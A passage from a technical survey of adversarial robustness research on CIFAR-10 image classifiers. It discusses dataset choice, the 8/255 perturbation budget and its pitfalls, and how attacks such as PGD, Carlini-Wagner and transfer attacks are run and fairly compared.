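At these rates, a CIFAR-10 experiment that takes a day would take more than three years on ImageNet with the same hardware, but this overstates the difference in practice. ImageNet networks usually shrink the picture in their first few layers, while the wide networks popular on CIFAR-10 keep it at full size for much longer, so the real ratio per image is well below 49. Much of the remaining gap comes from the number of training images. Even a ratio of a hundred would make most ideas impractical for a university group that wanted to try several versions of a defence.

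Testing also takes a lot of computation, because every test image needs its own attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 1,000 ImageNet images, and Dong and colleagues did the same in their 2019 comparison of defences. The smaller sample gives a less precise score: for a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1 point either way with 10,000 images and about 3 points with 1,000. For many new defences, researchers report an improvement of only a point or two, which a test on 1,000 images can easily miss.

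Some methods need more computation as the number of classes grows. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports that FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, does not scale to ImageNet or even to CIFAR-100 for this reason.

Researchers needed a dataset that was hard enough to separate good defences from bad ones and small enough to attack many times over. They avoided ImageNet because it required too much computation, and they left MNIST because it was too easy, even though it required less computation than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 met both conditions, but so did some of its rivals, including SVHN and CIFAR-100. The example set by earlier papers probably mattered more in the choice among these datasets.

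### Shared code and released models

A new defence is easier to judge if its score can be compared with older ones, and easier to build if it can start from someone else's working code. Both are reasons to use the same dataset as the previous paper. The organisers of the CIFAR-10 challenge hoped that later work on defences would copy their format, to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

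The choice of dataset sometimes depended on which trained networks other people had put online. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* compares its method with the defence from Mądry's group on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but with adversarial logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet, and gives the availability of trained networks as the reason.

Later research also reused the challenge code. ecosyste.ms, an index of public software, lists the code for Adversarial Vertex Mixup, a defence presented at a major computer vision conference in 2020, as a modified copy of the challenge repository. Anyone who starts from that code gets CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 and a standard network. This example shows how later work could keep a choice made in 2017 without anyone having to justify it again, though it doesn't establish how common this was.

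Some shared tools did not favour CIFAR-10. Dong, Fu and colleagues offered a common code base with eight trained models each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, described in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, the slides for their comparison of defences. Researchers who only wanted to test an attack could use either dataset, but those who wanted to train a new defence still needed the compute for a full training run.

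In 2020, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* re-tested 49 models from recent defence papers, excluding defences that use randomness. Most of the models used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and the paper refers to "the few models on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet".

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard is a rough measure of how dominant CIFAR-10 became. In 2026, *VanillaBench* counted the adversarially trained models in each of the leaderboard's four tracks.

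| Track | Perturbation budget | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 30 |

The two CIFAR-10 tracks hold 118 of the 186 models, or 63%. CIFAR-10's main track has more than two and a half times as many models as CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of images at the same size, so a training run takes about the same amount of computation, and computation alone doesn't explain the gap. CIFAR-100 is harder, with only a tenth as many pictures of each class, and that may put some researchers off. But a harder test should also appeal to researchers who want room for improvement, so much of the difference probably comes from habit and from the wish to compare with earlier results.

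These leaderboard counts are cumulative. The 98 models in the main track date from 2018 to 2024, so the counts reflect current research less well. The leaderboard also lists only models that somebody has submitted or released, and it leaves out papers that propose attacks.

Recent papers give more direct evidence. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes replacing the last layer of a robust network with one that compares distances between features. Wang introduces the idea with an experiment on CIFAR-10, then tests it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Wang cuts down only ImageNet, to 10,000 training images and 5,000 test images, and gives the computation needed to generate adversarial examples as one reason. The reported gains on ImageNet range from 1.5 to 2.7 points. With 5,000 test images, each score has a margin of error of up to 1.4 points, although comparing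 models on the same images cancels some of that noise.

Saving computation is a weaker reason for staying with CIFAR-10 at the top of the leaderboard, where training now requires a lot of it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. That is at least a fortieth of the computation used to train Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama language model, which took about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations by the rule of thumb they use for language models.

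Other researchers can start from released weights instead of training a robust model from scratch. Wang's experiments use existing robust models, including Bartoldson and colleagues', and retrain only the last layer. This takes far less computation, so a single author can build on a model that only a well-equipped laboratory could have trained.

Bartoldson and colleagues also have a scientific reason for staying with what they call a "toy" dataset. Researchers have tried for years to make classifiers robust on CIFAR-10 and still haven't succeeded. If it can't be done for ten classes of tiny pictures, they argue, protecting much larger models may be impractical or even impossible. To find out what was limiting the scores, they trained 238 networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of data. Even with a national laboratory's computers, they needed small images to make that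 many runs feasible.

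## The size of the allowed perturbation

Every robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is specific to a perturbation budget. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the two usual budgets are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and 0.5 in the L2 norm.

Some papers use other budgets. Dong and colleagues set their L2 budget at 1.0. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. It also includes two L0 attacks, but lists them with the L1 attacks because their changes stay within the L1 budget. Switching 12 colour values from one end of the scale to the other, for example, gives an L1 distance of exactly 12. Croce and colleagues had no leaderboard for L1 or L0, but named both as candidates for future leaderboards.

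### Where 8/255 came from

Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017 and did not explain the number. They wrote that the permitted changes should capture how similar two images look, and they chose the L-infinity norm because earlier work had treated it as a natural one. This justifies keeping the changes small, but doesn't explain why they chose 8 rather than 6 or 10. The only firm upper limit they mention is 0.5, at which any image can be turned uniform grey. That is about sixteen times their budget.

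Later papers kept the budget of 8/255 so that they could compare their results with Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the TRADES training recipe, used 0.031, or almost 8/255. It reported 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% for the 2017 network. The comparison would mean little if the budgets differed much. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) examined 22 papers from recent machine-learning conferences. Twelve gave results for a single budget, and only five tested a wide range. As far as Risse and colleagues knew, nobody had given reasons for the customary values.

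Croce and colleagues assume that the established budgets preserve the true label, and one way to check this is to measure how far apart the classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in the L-infinity norm. The permitted versions of two such images can't overlap unless the budget reaches half of that, 0.106, which is more than three times 8/255. So a classifier could in principle be right on every permitted version of every training image. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a special two-layer network, with a hidden layer about as large as the dataset, can do this. But the proof only covers the images in the dataset, and a network that simply memorised them would satisfy it.

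The separation between classes is also weak evidence about what people see. The L-infinity distance between two photographs depends only on the colour value where they differ most. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) points out that this distance is nearly always close to 1, so it hardly distinguishes similar pictures from dissimilar ones. The separation doesn't help much in choosing a training budget either. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training budgets below a fifth of the value the separation suggested. Measuring the separation rules out the objection that classes overlap at 8/255, but it doesn't show that 8/255 is the right budget.

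### How much the choice matters

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) tests one network at several perturbation budgets. The network is a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES at 8/255, and its clean accuracy is 82.26%.

| L-infinity budget in the test | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 67.17% |
| 8/255 | 49.13% |
| 10/255 | 40.25% |
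| 12/255 | 32.13% |

Each extra step of 1/255 in the allowed perturbation lowers this network's accuracy under attack by a little over four points. A two-point improvement from a new defence therefore has about the same effect as reducing the perturbation by half a step. Training against larger perturbations also lowers clean accuracy, which was 88.30% when the same recipe used training perturbations of up to 4/255 and 76.49% when it used up to 12/255.

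The budget can also change which defence comes out ahead. Risse and colleagues compared four ways of training a small CIFAR-10 network. These are their results, converted from error rates to robust accuracies:

| Budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Adversarial training with wider margins | Wider margins for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
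| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. The reversal is probably larger than it would be among leaderboard models, which are mostly trained for the budget used in the test. At least one of the networks compared here was trained for a budget of only 2/255. Still, a ranking at one budget can't show which method is more robust in general, so Risse and colleagues recommend plotting the score over the whole range of budgets, as Dong and colleagues did.

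A curve can also show that a defence works only up to the chosen budget. Training may push a classifier's decision boundaries just past that budget and leave it fragile to larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues saw bends near the training budget in their curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and thought this might be the cause.

### The geometry of the budgets

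If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74,$$

which is about three and a half times the usual L2 budget. The table makes the same calculation for the other budgets, with one step meaning 1/255.

| Budget | Change per value if spread evenly | L2 length of that change | Most that one value can change |
|---|---|---|---|
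| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 steps | 1.74 | 8 steps |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3 steps | 0.50 | 127.5 steps |
| L1, 12 | 1.0 step | 0.22 | 255 steps |

An attacker with the L2 budget can change 254 values by 8 steps each, but can't change every value by that much. The attacker could instead change a single value by half its full range. Each of the two standard budgets therefore allows some changes that the other does not.

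The L2 test does seem easier. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed two ResNet-50 networks from the same software library, one scoring 49.25% on the L-infinity board and the other 69.24% on the L2 board. But the ratio of lengths overstates the difference. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) trained a ResNet-18 against L2 changes of 1.0 and measured a robust accuracy just above 50%, close to the 49.13% of the TRADES ResNet-18 at 8/255. The training and attacks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an L2 budget of about 1.0, rather than 1.74, is as hard as 8/255. This makes sense because an L2 attacker can concentrate the change on the values that matter most to the classifier, while an L-infinity attacker has to spread it out.

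L2 lengths are even less useful for comparing datasets, because they depend on image size. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of about 6.1 over 150,528 colour values, three and a half times the CIFAR-10 figure, even though each value may change only half as much. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224 pixels by turning each pixel into a 7-by-7 block leaves the picture looking the same but makes every L2 distance seven times as long. A change of 8/255 to every value would then have a length of about 12.2, twice what the ImageNet budget allows.

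ImageNet's larger images can hold fine patterns that don't fit in 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so halving the allowed perturbation doesn't make it half as hard to defend. Whether having more input values in itself makes a classifier more vulnerable is a separate question.

### Mistakes in applying a budget

8/255 is 0.03137, so a budget of 0.031 allows only 7.9 steps. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses 8/256, which is 7.97 steps. Scores fall by a little over four points per step, so using 0.031 instead of 8/255 should add about 0.4 points. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trained and tested TRADES networks at both 0.031 and 8/255. In six of seven matched settings, the score at 8/255 was lower by 0.03 to 0.84 points, and in the seventh it was 0.32 points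 higher. The networks were trained separately, so part of the spread is chance.

A gain of 0.4 points from using 0.031 instead of 8/255 is small compared with the effect of ordinary training choices. Changing only the penalty on large weights raised the robust accuracy of one of Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks from 46.43% to 52.19%. But 0.4 points can decide a close ranking. RobustBench marks entries that use 0.031, and in late 2020 one of them had 53.57%, just above two models with 53.51% and 53.42% at the full 8/255. The smaller perturbation could account for its lead.

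A much larger error comes from normalisation. Many networks first subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 to the normalised value is a change of only 2/255 to the image, so the attack is four times too weak. The TRADES network in the earlier table would score over 67% instead of 49%, since it reaches 67.17% even at 4/255. To avoid this, an evaluator can treat normalisation as the network's first layer and apply the budget to the unnormalised image. Dong and colleagues state that their budgets are for images on a scale from 0 to 1.

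Attacks usually compute fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole steps, so saving the image rounds those values. If the limit is 8 steps, the rounded image stays within it, because the original values are whole numbers too. A limit of 0.031 is about 7.9 steps, so a change of that size rounds up to 8 and exceeds the limit. Rounding also erases any change smaller than half a step, which may undo an attack that relies on many tiny changes. If the threat model requires a real image file, the evaluator should round first and then check both the size of the change and the prediction.

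Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 252 can rise by only 3 steps, whatever the budget. An attack that ignores this limit uses colours no image can contain, and the resulting robust accuracy may be too low. Under the L2 norm, if an attack uses its whole budget and then clips the values that fall outside the range, the remaining change is smaller than the budget allows. A better attack would use the difference to change other values, so clipping alone can make a model look more robust than it is.

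### Why robustness in one norm may not carry over

Every change within 8/255 in the L-infinity norm has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so a model that withstood all L2 changes of that size would also withstand the standard L-infinity attack. However, perfect robustness at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm guarantees robustness only to L2 changes of up to 0.031, because a larger L2 limit would let an attacker change a single colour value by more than 8/255. Robustness to larger L2 changes depends on what the model has learned.

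Training against changes in one norm sometimes helps against changes in another. In Risse and colleagues' experiments, one training method gave better results in both the L-infinity and L2 norms when it used L-infinity changes than when it used L2 changes. The L-infinity version also did better in both norms than a method designed for several norms at once.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested how far robustness to L-infinity attacks carries over to other norms. The test covered ten CIFAR-10 models from the L-infinity leaderboard, with published robust accuracies from 43% to 71%. It used Auto-ART, a software framework that runs attacks in several norms and reports both the average and the worst result. Average robust accuracy over the norms was 12.3 points below the L-infinity score, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. L1 attacks lowered accuracy the most in all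 four models that Talluri shows in detail.

The size of these drops is hard to interpret because Talluri lists L1 budgets from 1 to 10 and L2 budgets from 0.1 to 2.0 but doesn't say which of them produced the drops. An L2 budget of 2.0 is four times the usual one, and a large enough budget in any norm would make every model fail. The preprint is also inconsistent about its main result, the gap between average and worst-case robustness, which is 23.5 points in the abstract and 11.2 in the results section.

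Talluri used only one L1 attack, which is a less serious weakness because a better attack could only lower the L1 scores further. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* gives a reason to expect lower scores, since training a network against one L1 attack protected it from that attack but didn't seem to protect it from others.

MultiRobustBench (2023), a broader study, supports the same conclusion. It tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing. A worst case over that many attacks and strengths is a very severe test, but together with the geometry, the result is good reason not to read an L-infinity score as a measure of general robustness.

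### Random corruptions instead of an attacker

CIFAR-10-C is a version of the test set with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, at several levels of severity. The corruptions imitate changes that can happen to a photograph without an attacker. They are often plainly visible, and no norm limits their size. Nobody searches for corruptions that fool the classifier, so the score is the accuracy averaged over all corruption types and severities.

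That average can hide complete failure on one kind of corruption. A model that gets every image right under 14 kinds of corruption and every image wrong under a fifteenth has an average of 93.3%, but its robust accuracy would be zero if an attacker could choose the corruption.

Robustness to attacks and robustness to common corruptions are related. Croce and colleagues found that models trained to resist attacks, particularly in the L2 norm, tend to do significantly better on CIFAR-10-C than ordinary models. A good CIFAR-10-C score is much weaker evidence that a model resists attacks.

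### The case for norm budgets and against them

A norm budget is exact and easy to check. Anyone with the original image and the altered one can subtract them, find the largest difference and see whether it exceeds 8. Two research groups can therefore attack the same model years apart and confirm that they followed the same rule. The budget also defines the set of changes that adversarial training searches and the claim that certification methods try to prove.

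The main criticism is that people don't judge images this way. If a photograph of a cat moves one pixel to the left, hardly anyone will notice, but colour values along the cat's outline may change by 100 steps, far more than the standard budget allows. Under that budget, a change of 8 steps also counts as harmless and a change of 9 is out of bounds, although nothing about human vision changes at that point. Risse and colleagues call the sharp cut-off a simplification, and Mądry and colleagues already asked for better notions of similarity in 2017.

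Croce and colleagues list several alternatives, including limits on shifts and rotations, on colour changes, and on distances inside a neural network. The last may match perception better, but it is harder to trust as a limit because an attacker might fool the network that measures the distance.

They defend norm budgets modestly, calling robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient and warning that a good leaderboard score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. On this view, a failure at 8/255 is more informative than a success. The argument holds only if the altered image still shows its original class, which may not be true of every change that 8/255 allows.

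## How attacks are run and compared on CIFAR-10

A norm and a budget define which altered images an attacker may use, and an attack is a procedure for searching those images for one the model misclassifies. A poor search inflates robust accuracy, so a reader comparing two scores needs to know how each attack searched and how much computation it used.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack of 2014 is known as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It changes every colour value by the full budget at once:

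$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. If the gradient for three colour values is 0.3, −0.002 and 0.05, and the budget is 8/255, the attack changes them by +8/255, −8/255 and +8/255, so a value that hardly affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly.

If the loss were perfectly linear, FGSM would find the best possible change under an L-infinity limit, because each value contributes most when it moves as far as it can in the right direction. But a real network's loss curves, so the gradient describes it only close to the original image, and eight steps away the loss may already be falling again. FGSM includes no check for this, which makes it fast but weak.

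### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity limit, the projection clips each colour value separately to its permitted range.

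An attack with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8 can move a colour value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128. Suppose that raising the value increases the loss for the first five steps, and then the gradient changes sign.

| Step | Sign of gradient | Value before projection | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | + | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | + | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | + | 128 | 128 |
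| 5 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 6 | − | 126 | 126 |

Projection first changes the value at step 5, when it returns 130 to 128. The value can still decrease at step 6 if the sign of its gradient changes. This may happen because the other 3,071 values have also changed, and the effect of one value on the loss depends on the rest.

An attack can miss the highest loss if its steps are too large or too small. A pixel value that starts at 120 and moves in steps of 2 is always even, so if the loss peaks at 127, the attack jumps back and forth between 126 and 128. With steps of 0.1, twenty steps move the value by at most 2, although it may change by up to 8. APGD, a later version of PGD and the core of AutoAttack, shortens its steps when progress stalls.

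PGD usually begins at a random point in the permitted set, so the value above might start at 115. Evaluators often run several restarts, each from a different random point, and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

Under an L2 limit, PGD divides the gradient by its L2 length before taking a step. If the total change to the image is then longer than the limit, the projection scales it down to the limit. For example, if the change has a length of 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, the projection multiplies every entry by 0.625.

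### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 sets no budget in advance. Its L2 version looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a target class $t$, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} f(x+\delta)_i - f(x+\delta)_t,\ 0\Big).$$

The part after $c$ measures how far the target class is behind the leading class, using the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. If a photograph of a cat scores 6.0 for cat and 4.5 for dog, and the target is dog, the gap is 1.5. Once dog overtakes cat, this part is zero and the attack can improve only by making the change smaller. The attack therefore tends to end just past the boundary between the two classes, whereas PGD often uses its whole budget.

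The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two parts. If it is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is unchanged, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner's program repeats the search with different values of $c$, narrowing the interval between a value that fails and one that works. It also writes each altered colour value as $\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over $w$, so it never has to clip invalid colours.

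### The Boundary Attack and the one-pixel attack

Wieland Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack (2018) needs only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the network does not assign to the original photograph's class, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. In each round, it takes a small step that keeps the image at roughly the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original. If the network still gives a wrong class, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise, it tries another direction. Over many rounds, the image comes to resemble the original more closely while still being misclassified. The attack often needs many thousands of queries per image.

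Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used a network's output probabilities to search for a single pixel whose change would fool it. They allowed any new colour, so the attack limits how many pixels change but not by how much. Each pixel has three colour values, so changing one pixel can give an L0 norm of up to 3 if the norm counts colour values.

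Their search method is differential evolution, which keeps a population of 400 candidates. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The program makes new candidates by combining three existing ones, chosen at random:

$$v = x_{r_1} + 0.5\,(x_{r_2}-x_{r_3}).$$

The paper's formula has a plus sign inside the bracket, but the standard method uses a difference. With the difference, three candidates with red values of 200, 90 and 50 produce a new one with a red value of 220. Each new candidate replaces its parent if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search ends after at most 100 rounds.

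Su and colleagues' headline success rate on CIFAR-10, 68.36%, overstates how well their attack works on the usual test set. They measured it on a set from the competition site Kaggle, where some images were blurred or rotated or had bad pixels. They included images that the networks had misclassified, and took the networks' predictions as the true labels. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, with only correctly classified images, the untargeted attack succeeded on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of 500 images for three undefended networks. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) likewise counts only images that the network first classified correctly. The survey *Adversarial Examples* gives a different figure, 70.97%, which doesn't match the current version of Su and colleagues' paper.

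Succeeding on about three images in ten is still striking for an attack that changes one pixel in 1,024. On ImageNet the attack changed one pixel in 51,529 and succeeded on 16.04% of 150 images. That test used only AlexNet, an old network that was just 57% accurate without an attack, so the difference in success rates between the datasets may be due as much to the networks as to the image sizes.

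### Transfer from a substitute model

A transfer attack runs PGD or another white-box attack on a substitute model. Transfer attacks against Mądry and colleagues' defended network worked much better when the substitute had the same defensive training.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested the pattern on a much larger scale in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which first appeared in November 2025. They used nine attacks and 181 models. On CIFAR-10 they attacked 12 undefended and 66 defended targets with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet they attacked 68 undefended and 17 defended targets with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the average increase in the targets' error rates, in percentage points. The defended substitute in each case is the one with median robustness.

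| Substitute | Target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| Defended | Undefended | 20.9 | 8.2 |
| Undefended | Defended | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended | Defended | 9.0 | 4.2 |

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks transferred better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. Earlier comparisons used only undefended substitutes, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the most successful attack from an undefended substitute added 4.6 points to the error of defended models, while the most successful attack from a defended substitute added 17.2. On ImageNet, the figures were 3.7 and 8.2.

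The best attack raised the average error of undefended CIFAR-10 models from 6.0% to 98.4%, but on ImageNet the highest average error was 71.1%, up from 24.2%. The ImageNet budget was half as large and the models were different, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference between the datasets comes from the images.

Some individual attacks were exceptions. LGV, which continues to train its substitute at a high learning rate, caused 95.5% error on undefended CIFAR-10 models even when it started from the most robust substitute. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training removes the substitute's robustness.

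They also report that a defended substitute's robustness doesn't predict how well attacks transfer from it. They tried ten substitutes and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten substitutes, chance could plausibly produce any correlation weaker than about 0.63, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which search for an error within a set limit on perturbation size. The Carlini-Wagner and Boundary attacks are minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A success rate from the first kind can't be compared with an average perturbation size from the second.

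A curve of robust accuracy against budget puts them on the same scale. Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest successful change that an attack finds for image $i$, with $d_i=0$ if the network was wrong from the start. The robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of the $N$ images for which $d_i$ is larger than $\varepsilon$:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d_i>\varepsilon].$$

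A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point per run, but the evaluator can repeat it on each image, doubling the budget until the attack succeeds and then narrowing the range to find the smallest budget that works.

Suppose two attacks on five correctly classified images find these smallest changes, in steps of 1/255:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Better of the two |
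|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The two attacks look equal if they are compared only at the usual budget of 8, where each breaks four of the five images and robust accuracy is 20%. At a budget of 4, robust accuracy is 40% under attack A and 100% under attack B. At 10, attack B breaks all five images, while attack A still misses one.

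Scionis and colleagues compared 20 defended CIFAR-10 models by drawing a curve for each, and found that 17 moved at least five places in the L2 ranking as the budget varied. The L-infinity ranking was steadier at larger budgets. Above the standard budget, they found only one pair of models whose L-infinity curves crossed, and that pair was on ImageNet.

### Why undefended models separate attacks poorly

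At 8/255, a strong attack fools an undefended CIFAR-10 network on almost every image. In the transfer results, an attack reaches 98.4% error without any access to its targets, so a white-box attack on the same models can do at most 1.6 points better. One attack might need one step of 1/255 for a typical image and another might need seven, but both would score close to 100%.

Differences between attacks show up again when they are compared at smaller budgets or over the full range of budgets. They also show up on defended networks such as Mądry and colleagues', on which a twenty-step attack clearly beat a one-step attack at the same budget. But an attack may happen to suit one particular defence, so a fair comparison needs several networks, both defended and undefended.

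### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of two attacks should use the same networks, images, norm and budget for both, but papers often differ in these settings. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), for example, tests on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 12.75/255 and an L2 budget of 1.0. These are well above the usual 8/255 and 0.5, so its success rates shouldn't be compared directly with results at the standard budgets.

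The attacks should also use similar amounts of computation. A common measure is the number of queries, where each forward pass counts as one query and each backward pass, which gives a gradient, counts as another. Counting steps is not enough, because some attacks call the network more often per step than others.

| Attack on one image | Forward and backward queries |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40 |
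| PGD, 100 steps, five runs | 1,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 steps, one value of $c$ | 20,000 |

Black-box attacks make only forward queries, but their results still depend on how many queries are allowed. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* allows each attack 1,000 queries per image. The one-pixel attack used between 12,400 and 20,000 on average, depending on the network, so a 1,000-query limit would usually have stopped it long before it finished.

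Su and colleagues compared their search with random single-pixel changes and report success rates of 63.5% to 72.9% for the search and 15.6% to 49.7% for the random changes. The comparison is unclear because they describe 100 random attempts per image in one place and state in another that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If the first description is right, much of the search's advantage may come from its extra attempts.

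Restarts and tuning can also make a comparison unfair. Five restarts give an attack five chances per image, so the other attack should get the same total number of queries, to be used in any way. Researchers who try ten step sizes for a new attack but run the older one with its default settings mostly measure the effect of tuning. The program should also keep the best image it finds, since the last one may be worse.

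Giving every attack the same number of queries isn't necessarily efficient. When Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks to work together, they gave some attacks only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because more would rarely have led to a smaller change to the image. Equal limits are suitable for comparing single attacks, but when testing a defence, the total number of queries matters more than how the evaluator divides them.

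### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) applied these rules to 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. The targets were four ImageNet networks and five CIFAR-10 networks, one undefended and four with different defences. Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes. A wrapper around each network counted the queries, recorded the best image so far and stopped returning useful outputs once the limit was reached. The tests used the entire CIFAR-10 test set but only 5,000 ImageNet images.

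They score attacks by "optimality", which compares an attack's curve with the best result that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. Let $A_a$ be the area under the attack's curve and $A_*$ the area under the curve for those best results. Both areas run from zero to $\varepsilon_0$, the smallest budget at which the best results leave no image correctly classified. With clean accuracy $\rho(0)$, the optimality is

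$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

In the five-image example, $\varepsilon_0$ is 10 and the clean accuracy is 1. The area under each curve equals the average of the smallest changes, with anything above 10 counted as 10. This area is 5.4 for attack A, 6.8 for attack B and 5.0 when the better attack is used on each image. Attack A therefore has an optimality of $(10-5.4)/(10-5)=92\%$, and attack B has 64%, although the two attacks tied at a budget of 8.

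In these results for L2 attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, an attack succeeds if it finds an adversarial example with a perturbation of any size, so the success rate doesn't measure how large the perturbations are.

| Attack | Library | Success rate | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | original code | 100% | 98.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | AdvLib | 100% | 96.0% |
| PGD | FoolBox | 100% | 93.6% |
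| PGD | AdvLib | 100% | 78.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | TorchAttacks | 100% | 65.3% |
| FGSM, L2 version | FoolBox | 98.6% | 45.5% |

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in performance than two different attacks. In the L1 tests on CIFAR-10, APGD had an average optimality of 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the limit of 2,000 queries before the program could try smaller perturbation budgets, so the gap might shrink with a higher limit.

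An attack that does well on CIFAR-10 may do poorly on ImageNet. The original APGD code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10, close to the best L-infinity attack, but only 39.1% on ImageNet, where the AdvLib version scored 97.0%. The two versions use different loss functions, which probably explains the gap on ImageNet.

An attack's performance also depends on the network it targets. An L2 attack called FAB had an optimality of about 97% on the undefended network, but the same code scored 1.2% on a network whose design disrupts gradients. No attack averaged 100% across all the networks. Most of the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step, and many shorten their steps as they run.

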